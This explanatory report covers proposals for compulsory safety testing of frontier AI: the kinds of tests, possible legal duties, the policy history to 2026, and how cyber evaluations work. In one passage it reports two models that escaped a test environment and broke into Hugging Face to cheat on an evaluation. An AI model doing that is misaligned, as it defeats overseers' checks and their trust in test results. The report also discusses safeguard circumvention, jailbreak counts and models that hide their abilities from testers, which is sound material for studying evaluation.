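# Required safety testing of AI systems: what it would involve and who would carry it out

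## What is an AI safety test, and what can a government require?

An AI safety test, or evaluation, is a structured attempt to find out whether an AI system can do or does something harmful, and whether the safeguards against that harm work. AI developers run most of these tests, and government bodies and outside specialists run others. Much of the work concerns general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many uses. The model behind a chatbot is one example. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

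Safety testing began as a voluntary practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey with over 100 expert contributors, found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. Proposals for compulsory testing would go further. In one version, the regulators of particular sectors, such as medicine, finance and transport, would gradually add AI tests to their existing work. The substance of any such proposal depends on which kind of test its supporters have in mind and exactly what the law would require a developer to do.

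### Four kinds of test

Organisations use different terms, but most safety tests fall into four kinds. These roughly match the four priorities in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of the first state body for testing advanced AI.

A test of dangerous capability measures what a model can do, even if it does not do it in ordinary use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a procedure that starts from a threshold, the level of ability at which severe harm becomes possible. Testers give the model proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful act, and judge from its performance how close it is to the threshold. For example, they cannot directly observe whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with the model's help, but they can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on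 synthesising a pathogen. Developers typically run these tests before adding protections, according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. They may also train the model further or connect it to extra tools, because the aim is to find the upper limit of its ability. This work is called elicitation, and a test with too little of it will understate what the model can do.

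Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or restricting who may use it. Testers try to get round them. If a capability test has shown that a model can explain a difficult step in making a pathogen, for example, a safeguard tester tries to get the same explanation from the version that the public will use by disguising the request. Such attempts often succeed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use.

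These first two results should be read together, because weak safeguards matter mainly when a model has dangerous capabilities. If someone steals a copy of the model and removes its safeguards, only the capability result still describes the danger.

A third kind of test measures a model's propensities, or how it tends to behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so, and therefore has the capability without the propensity. A propensity test might give a model an office task, forbid it one of the available tools, make the permitted method slow, and record which method it uses. *PropensityBench* (2025) is a collection of such tests covering cybersecurity, chemical and biological security, and "self-proliferation", a model's tendency to preserve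 or spread itself. Many existing tests are cruder and only ask the model questions. The answers are a doubtful guide to the behaviour of agents, AI systems that carry out actions, because answering a question about a situation is different from acting in it.

Tests of effects on users involve human participants. In an uplift study, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, one group uses a frontier model while a control group has only web search, and both attempt steps from a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference in their success is an estimate of the danger the model adds. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that developers should make such studies standard practice, because current testing relies too heavily on methods that leave out the user. Models can also harm the users themselves. The UK government put psychological effects and manipulation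 on its institute's list, and expected to study them partly after release, from usage data and incident reports.

Two common testing methods are benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, which allows comparison between models. Red-teaming is a search for flaws in which the testers usually act as an adversary. Either method can serve more than one of the four purposes.

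### Models, products and audits

The same general-purpose model may be used in a public chatbot, a hospital's triage tool and a bank's system for answering complaints. A model-level test examines the model before anyone knows all these uses. A product-level test examines one of the products in the setting where people will use it. A model-level test could show that the model helps with writing malicious software, but not whether the triage tool misses heart attacks in patients who describe their symptoms in a second language. That depends on the hospital's patients, its instructions to the model, and what the nurses do with the tool's advice.

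Model-level and product-level tests cannot replace each other. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that improving a model benefits the many applications that depend on it, and that a check on a company further down the chain is fully credible only if somebody has also checked the underlying model. They still expect high-risk settings to need sector-specific checks. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes an existing product-level requirement in the EU's AI Act, under which high-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the product meets the legal requirements, before they go on the market. Medical and transport regulators are used to duties of this sort, but model-level testing fits less easily into their work because a general-purpose model belongs to no particular sector.

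An audit is an outside check of whether a developer follows stated rules. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) says these rules may be a law, a technical specification or a set of voluntary principles. A developer might promise in its safety framework, its published rules for testing models and using the results, to test whether each model helps with cyberattacks before releasing it. The test would show whether the model gives such help, while an auditor would check whether the company ran the test when it said it would and then did what the framework prescribes. A company with lax rules could therefore pass an audit while releasing a dangerous model, and a company with a harmless model could fail one. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing depends on having meaningful standards to audit against.

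Tests and audits overlap in practice, because an auditor may run tests to gather evidence, and many writers use the words loosely. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts testing, monitoring and compliance checks all as auditing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on AI audits, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in a defined quality standard. A bill that calls for "audits" of AI may therefore mean anything from a review of paperwork to an attack on the model by outside experts, depending on its detailed provisions.

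### Five legal duties, from weakest to strongest

A legal duty to test can take at least five forms. The table orders them by how much of the decision they take away from the developer.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a testing policy | State publicly how it tests its models and what it does with the results | Which tests to run and how demanding to make them |
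| 2. Run tests and report them | Carry out tests and give the results to an authority or the public | How to respond to the results, and often how to test |
| 3. Submit to outside testing | Give independent or government testers access to the model and the information they need | What to fix and whether to release |
| 4. Act on the findings | Reduce the dangers that tests reveal, for instance with stronger safeguards or a later release | Which remedy to use and, at first, whether it is enough |
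| 5. Obtain approval before release | Submit evidence and wait until a public authority agrees | When to apply and with what evidence |

The first duty is the most common starting point in the United States. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The duty is weak because a developer can satisfy it with an undemanding policy, but it does give outsiders a written promise to compare with the company's conduct.

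The effect of the second duty depends on how the law is worded. If developers must report only the tests they choose to run, they can run few of them, so the law would need to specify which tests they must run and report. The third duty would change who controls the terms of access. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers that open their systems to outsiders usually do so under individual contracts, and can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the testers may publish. Some developers now favour a legal rule. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted independent assessment and evaluation "gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment.

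The fourth duty has a voluntary precedent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how many companies have named capability thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny and added safeguards when a model crosses them. A legislature could make those commitments binding. It could also impose a general duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. A developer that released a model unchanged after its own tests had revealed a serious danger would then presumably find its decision hard to defend.

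An approval rule keeps a model off the market until the authority approves it, whereas a power to block lets the developer release it unless the authority objects. A power to block is a lighter burden on developers, but it requires officials to notice the danger in time. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that US Senate negotiators wanted a power to block together with a duty of care. The White House had taken the opposite position in June 2026, with an executive order that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as stopping short of licensing or compulsory clearance. An approval rule also requires someone to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, which existing testing bodies have avoided. The UK government said at the outset that its institute would not designate any system as "safe"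 or be responsible for release decisions.

The scale is a simplification. The third duty can exist without the first, since a government could test models in secret without making any developer publish a policy. The scale also doesn't show who writes the standard. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies insist that government should write it, not the companies. A strict official standard for a published policy might constrain a developer more than a duty to report tests it chose itself.

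### From Bletchley to January 2025

The first international agreement on testing was voluntary. On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the heads of ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. According to the summary in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that developers are responsible for safety testing and that governments have an increasing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after deployment. A UK government press release presented this as a move away from companies alone judging the safety of their models. The headline of an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, overstates the agreement. The participants "acknowledged" responsibilities and announced plans "depending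 on their circumstances", but the statement does not oblige companies to hand over models, and there is no penalty for declining. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk the day before but was not a party to the statement on testing.

The United States had already gone further. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report the results of red-team tests covering risks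 such as biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to replicate itself.

Linklaters (2026), another law firm, describes the order as having imposed testing and reporting requirements. The order's text supports the reporting part of that description better than the testing part. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, had produced guidance on red-teaming, the order covered any relevant testing "that the company has conducted". A company that had conducted none would apparently have had no results to send. On the scale above, the order only partly reached the second duty.

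The Commerce Department sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that it was compelling developers to report their safety test results. The tests still had no common standard (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*), so officials could not assume that one company's results were comparable with another's. In September the department proposed replacing the one-off survey with quarterly reports.

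Critics doubted that the president had the power to do this. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier administrations had used the Defense Production Act for tangible supply and production problems, and that using it to regulate AI went beyond the statute. In its proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the department answered that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were coming to rely on AI models, so the government needed to know how developers had tested them. That reasoning supports requiring developers to supply information more strongly than it would support letting the government stop a release.

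In the meantime, the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, had established an expectation that frontier developers would voluntarily publish safety frameworks.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He considered the reporting duty too burdensome and harmful to innovation, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The companies' own frameworks did not depend on the order and continued to spread. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

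## Who proposed to make testing compulsory, and on what grounds?

Political promises of compulsory testing date back to the Bletchley summit. On the day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set out his testing plan there, the opposition Labour Party said that in government it would require AI companies to submit new models for independent safety tests before release. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported the promise and said it was unclear whether Sunak's own plan was voluntary or binding. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, made more detailed proposals in the spring of 2024.

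### Two proposals from 2024

Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, a summary of its advice to a US government agency, recommended making outside red-teaming a precondition for releasing advanced models. The company's more detailed *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024) predicted that some form of outside testing would eventually be "a legal requirement for widely deploying AI models". Anthropic expected this testing to complement the work of sector regulators, whose rules for particular uses do not fit general-purpose models.

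Anthropic wanted the law to require only a few tests, in areas where companies had poor incentives to govern themselves and the gain in safety outweighed the burden. It suggested starting with threats to national security, such as help with bioweapons or complex cyberattacks, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified and only governments can test for it. Private firms and universities could do much of the other testing, much as accountants audit company books. Before any of this became law, developers would try out the tests to see whether they worked. The trials would include a quick automated screening, with a deeper examination of models that raised concerns.

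Ada Lovelace Institute researchers spoke to dozens of specialists in AI evaluation and in the safety rules of other industries, and concluded that model-level tests were not enough. The institute's *Safety first?* (2024) therefore proposed making the UK's AI Safety Institute part of a wider regulatory structure. Sector regulators would work with it to test products in particular settings, checking both safety and effectiveness, as medicines regulators do with a new cancer drug. Parliament would give the AI Safety Institute and the regulators power to demand access to models, training data and documentation, and to block unsafe releases. *Safety first?* warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and that industry might have to pay through fees or levies.

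The two proposals could coexist, but they differ on what should happen after a bad test result. Anthropic described changing how it released the model and informing the relevant agencies, which leaves the decision with the company. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought testing had little value unless a public authority could refuse approval.

### The case for compulsion

Under a voluntary system the developer chooses the tests, marks them, and decides which models need them. In 2025 OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI may have been right, since some of its other models did better on many benchmarks, but nobody outside the company had a say. Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that existing practice suited companies better than the public. Commercial incentives led large developers to put performance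 and problems that might embarrass them ahead of problems that might do more harm to society.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) renewed the complaint after a series of incidents in July 2026. In the best known, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In its September letter to the Senate, ARI cited incidents of this kind as grounds for more examination of models before release. But the Hugging Face attack happened during such an examination, so it is better evidence for outside supervision of companies' tests than for more testing.

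Another argument for compulsory testing is that voluntary testing puts careful developers at a competitive disadvantage. A developer that tests thoroughly pays for staff and computing power and may have to postpone a release, while a less careful rival saves the money and gets to market first. OpenAI, for instance, said that tightening security around its training and evaluations had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic already had a policy of releasing only models that passed its safety tests, but in 2024 it called such policies insufficient because each depended on the decisions of a single private company. It wanted testing to apply to everyone developing frontier systems, as product standards do in food, medicine, cars and aerospace. A national law would equalise conditions only among the developers it covers, so Anthropic also hoped that countries would recognise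 one another's tests.

### Access that companies can withhold

When testing is voluntary, public testers also depend on developers' goodwill. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote, citing recent reporting, that three of the four major developers had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access it requested to their latest models. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not name the three developers, and it described the voluntary agreements as "fraying". Even when a company cooperated, testers could usually only send prompts to the model and read its answers, without seeing its training data.

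No comparable count exists for later years. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. In their letter, Fortune reported, they asked the company to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Without such a definition, a company can promise "pre-deployment" testing and carry it out after people have started using the model. A questioner in Parliament said Google DeepMind had provided early access to its next major model, Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. In January 2026 the minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*).

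Voluntary access has worked better in the United States. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and said developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had been submitting models since 2024. The agreements had no basis in statute, as The Next Web pointed out, so a company could presumably stop cooperating without breaking any law on testing.

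The British arrangement faltered in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second such case in a month for Anthropic. The companies may not have had a free choice. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that in October the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. A British law requiring access would have subjected the companies to conflicting demands from two governments. The Ada Lovelace Institute had suggested making access a condition of operating in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people, but a developer might well give up that market rather than defy the US government.

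Labour promised binding tests but has not introduced them since taking office in July 2024. In August 2025 the government was still preparing to consult on an AI bill, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri found that, in November 2026, the AI Security Institute still had no legal power to compel companies to share models. The institute does not campaign for that power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would help industry develop good practice.

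### Objections and replies

If legislators write a test before anyone understands the danger, companies may spend their effort on paperwork while the real risk goes unexamined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to hold this view. He recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so the company supported laws that required only disclosure. Mistakes would also be hard to undo, because regulations tend to accumulate. The objection still has force, because the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist.

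Supporters of compulsory testing usually reply that the law can start small. OpenAI would delay compulsory evaluation until CAISI had enough expertise and staff, although this leaves the starting date open. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued instead that regulators in other sectors can set and enforce standards because they can refuse approval, and that AI testing needs the same power behind it if its methods are to develop in the public interest. On that view, a government that waits for mature tests before taking any powers may wait a long time. The history of medicines regulation makes the argument plausible, but a regulator that relies on a poor test can also keep a harmless product off the market.

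Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules would push costs onto "smaller upstarts", which would need new staff, technology, policies and committees. OpenAI had made the same point to California's governor a year earlier, while arguing for fewer state requirements. The common response is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published alongside Amodei's essay in June 2026, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer had AI-related revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion.

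Thresholds like these largely resolve the objection for model-level tests but do much less for product-level tests. A company with five employees that sells a triage tool to hospitals can endanger as many patients as a large one, so a medical regulator would have little reason to exempt it. The cost to small firms is therefore a more serious problem for the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal than for Anthropic's.

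Testing delays useful products, and people lose the benefits while they wait. The Trump administration publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the US medicines regulator, because it feared losing ground to China (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Amodei shares some of this concern about regulation in other fields. He notes that a candidate drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, and he wants that process reformed before AI floods it with new medicines. For AI models he prefers the example of aviation. Delay can also reduce safety. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the defenders of critical infrastructure need the most capable models quickly to stay ahead of attackers.

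To limit delays, OpenAI proposed a legal deadline for CAISI's evaluations, after which a developer could release its model without penalty even if the evaluation was unfinished. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought such an evaluation would help developers, provided that it was quick and could not block a release by itself. With a deadline, however, an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. There is little evidence so far on how much government testing delays releases. After federal officials reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive", while Representative Josh Gottheimer complained of "far too much confusion" (Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026)). Altman spoke the day after his company announced the model's wide release, when he had little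 reason to criticise the reviewers.

### How the companies' positions moved

OpenAI has changed its position more than once. Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later he was lobbying against what the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls a minor safety provision. In 2025 the company lobbied against SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. On 2 June 2026 it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which asked for a federal law requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. Anthropic changed its position less. It had expected compulsory testing since 2024, but in 2025 it backed only transparency laws. In June 2026 it said that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and asked for compulsory testing and independent evaluation. The two companies disagreed about whether the government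 should be able to stop a release.

Amodei and OpenAI both cited new AI capabilities as their reason for proposing compulsory testing. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and Amodei took this as proof that the risks were no longer hypothetical. OpenAI put more weight on early signs that AI was speeding up AI development. It expected this to increase competitive pressure on developers and governments.

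The AI companies also had a practical reason to want a statute: the government had begun to intervene without one. It had imposed export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. Executives were complaining that these improvised measures were worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). A statute could give the companies fixed procedures and deadlines, and could also spare them from differing state rules. OpenAI asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework.

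OpenAI repeated its request in September, when Congress had still not passed a law. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to their own advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner in May 2026 quoted him with approval and argued that the company was trying to "pull the ladder up" behind it by supporting new liability and disclosure rules. Stanciuc was also sceptical of OpenAI's September request, saying that companies that ask for regulation usually want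 a particular kind. Axios observed that the largest developers already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complex certification process would require.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in compulsory testing. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules (The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026)), and a reputation for safety may reassure investors. Both would also benefit from closer scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei argues that these models are harder to keep safe because the developer cannot withdraw them or update their safeguards after release (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). His technical point is sound, but it also favours companies that sell access to closed models. Anthropic admitted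 in 2024 that it was "not an impartial actor" on this question, and proposed that independent bodies decide which abilities are dangerous and test open and closed models alike.

Anthropic and OpenAI reply that public testing would weaken their influence. Anthropic argued in 2024 that governments with their own testing capacity would depend less on large companies, and that an industry-run consortium would be more likely to adopt rules that only rich firms could afford. Lehane (2026) pointed out in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier developers already write most of their own rules, so democratic standards would reduce their power. This reply is persuasive only if the companies do not end up writing the public standards too, so it matters who drafts the tests and sets the thresholds.

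The capture argument gives less reason to doubt the need for testing itself, because many supporters of testing have no models to sell. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, two American consumer groups, signed ARI's letter calling for compulsory, independent audits. The signatories also wanted Congress to let states go further than any federal law, whereas OpenAI had asked Congress to override state rules on frontier safety.

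## What would a required test consist of?

A required test has to turn a general worry about a model into a result that a regulator can use. Published procedures for model-level tests share most steps. Testers choose the harms to look for, work out how each could happen, and decide what result would worry them. Then they get access to the model, draw out its best performance, attack its safeguards, judge the remaining risk, and write a report.

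Two official documents describe this work in detail. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, explains how the UK's testers worked in their first year. The institute has since published the design and results of many tests of how well AI systems can help with cyberattacks, so testing for that harm is the easiest to follow from start to finish.

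### Choosing the harms

The European code has a fixed list of four harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. Developers must also look for other harms that arise from the most advanced capabilities. A fixed list lets a regulator compare developers' results, but it will miss dangers that nobody foresaw. An open search may find those, but it gives the developer a large say in what counts as a danger. The AI Security Institute chose its subjects by how much harm they could do and whether government had expertise that others lacked.

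Testing before release may not suit every harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules, leaves manipulation mostly to monitoring after release. This is reasonable, because an influence campaign's success depends on audiences and fake accounts that a laboratory test lacks. But the European code requires measurable risk levels for manipulation, which OpenAI's framework does not list. Cyberattacks are easier to test, because testers can check whether a model breaks into a practice network.

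### Tracing the path to harm

"Help with cyberattacks" could mean correcting the grammar of a fraudulent email or taking over a company's network without human direction. Testers therefore need to specify who the attacker is, what they want to attack, which steps they must complete, and which of those steps the attacker cannot manage today. For example, a small criminal group that buys stolen passwords may get into a network easily but lack the skill to spread through it, so a test for that group should begin with the model already inside the network.

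The path also affects the details of the test. If the attacker is a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and the AI Security Institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations. The institute also found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so poor performance in one area is little reassurance about the others.

Detailed paths often contain sensitive information about methods and attackers, so a public standard could describe the attacker and keep the steps confidential. The European code already describes an attacker this way for a different purpose, protecting models from theft. Under the code, developers should prepare for a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. A similar description in a testing standard would stop developers from assuming a conveniently weak attacker.

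### Deciding what result would cause concern

OpenAI divides the cyber risk from its models into three tiers. A first-tier model gives help that is already publicly available, or some technical assistance with known methods of attack. A second-tier model removes obstacles that keep small groups from attacking on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A third-tier model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

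Testers still have to convert these descriptions of danger into scores. The AI Security Institute aims to define in advance which results would put a model over a threshold. It also writes its methods and a draft of the report before it receives the model, a practice called preregistration. This saves time when a release is close. It should also make a bad result harder to explain away, because the testers have already said what they would conclude from it.

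The score should show how close a model is to the threshold as well as whether it has crossed it. One of the AI Security Institute's practice networks, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, across four sections of the network and about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If the institute had counted only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that failed at the first step.

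Testers also need something to compare a score with. An uplift study, which includes a control group without the model, measures most directly what the model adds, but it is slow and expensive. Testers can instead time human experts on the same tasks. The institute did this for over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The cheapest option is to compare the model with earlier or rival models.

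The choice of comparison can change the verdict. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release it for anyone to download (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). It succeeded on none of 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a full attack, while leading US models succeeded on 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It did complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), and the testers judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended companies once it had been given access to the network. Kimi K3 therefore looks unremarkable compared with its American rivals, even though it would be a considerable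 help to a criminal who otherwise had no model.

Comparing models with their rivals can also make each new model look harmless, because the last one was nearly as dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. A legal standard for cyberattacks could also set a fixed date for comparison.

### Obtaining access

How much testers can find out depends on which versions of the model they can use and what else the developer shows them.

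| Type of access | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the model | A refusal may hide an ability |
| Version with few or no safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its protections | The version would be dangerous if it leaked |
| Permission to train the model further | Whether extra training adds abilities or removes refusals | The testers may create a more dangerous model |
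| Internal signals and written reasoning | Whether the model is holding back or has noticed the test | Developers risk exposing trade secrets |
| Records and staff | What the developer's own tests found and which safeguards it plans | Testers must trust what the developer chooses to show |

Access through the public interface is the easiest to arrange and needs little trust on either side, but it is not enough for a capability test. The AI Security Institute asks for the version that the public will use, a version without safeguards, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and permission to train the model further. It also asks for regular technical discussions with the developer's staff, who know best how to get good results from the model. The European code contains a similar list, but it requires some of the deeper access only "as appropriate", so developers could dispute how much they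 must provide.

A law could avoid that argument by specifying a level of access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, with auditors seeing more non-public information and relying less on the company's word at each higher level. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. To limit leaks, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

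Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that recorded them could train its next model on them. The code therefore forbids developers to store or analyse outside testers' work without permission. Testers need enough time as well, and the code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. If a release is closer than that, testers could do most of the work on an earlier, similar version, but the AI Security Institute says nobody has settled how similar the two versions must be.

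### Drawing out the best performance

In a cyber test, elicitation can include better instructions, a set of hacking tools and software that lets the model try again after a mistake. The European code requires testers to at least match the skill of the attackers in their scenario and the tools the model will have in ordinary use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports of their elicitation with this standard. Testers should practise on different tasks from the ones they score, or they may overstate what the model can do.

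A test's result can depend heavily on how much computing power the model is allowed to use. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and stop each attempt when it reaches a limit. In the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, measured by how long a human expert would take. No model completed the attack in The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it.

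A low token limit is still useful because it makes tests cheaper to run and, if it stays the same for years, allows a fair comparison between old and new models. The AI Security Institute keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for that comparison, although its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. To find the most a model can do, testers need to keep raising the limit until the results stop improving. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens.

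A regulation that specified a number of tokens would soon be out of date. The institute is working on a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more computing power no longer lets the model complete harder tasks. A rule could require testers to reach that point or, if they cannot afford that much computing power, to report the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

### Automated runs and human experts

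Automated tests are fast and broad. In some, the model answers hundreds of questions and another model marks the answers against a scheme written by experts. For cyber abilities, testers often use "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. A computer can check the result without human judgement. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks of this kind, which no model could complete before April 2025.

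Human experts can follow up a surprising answer and try approaches that nobody has programmed. At the AI Security Institute, some experts take the model through the known steps of a crime, while others start from a broad goal and see how far the model gets. But experts can examine only a few subjects, and they usually try each scenario once, so a result may be partly due to luck. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and uses those tests as a sign of what red-teaming and studies with human participants would probably find.

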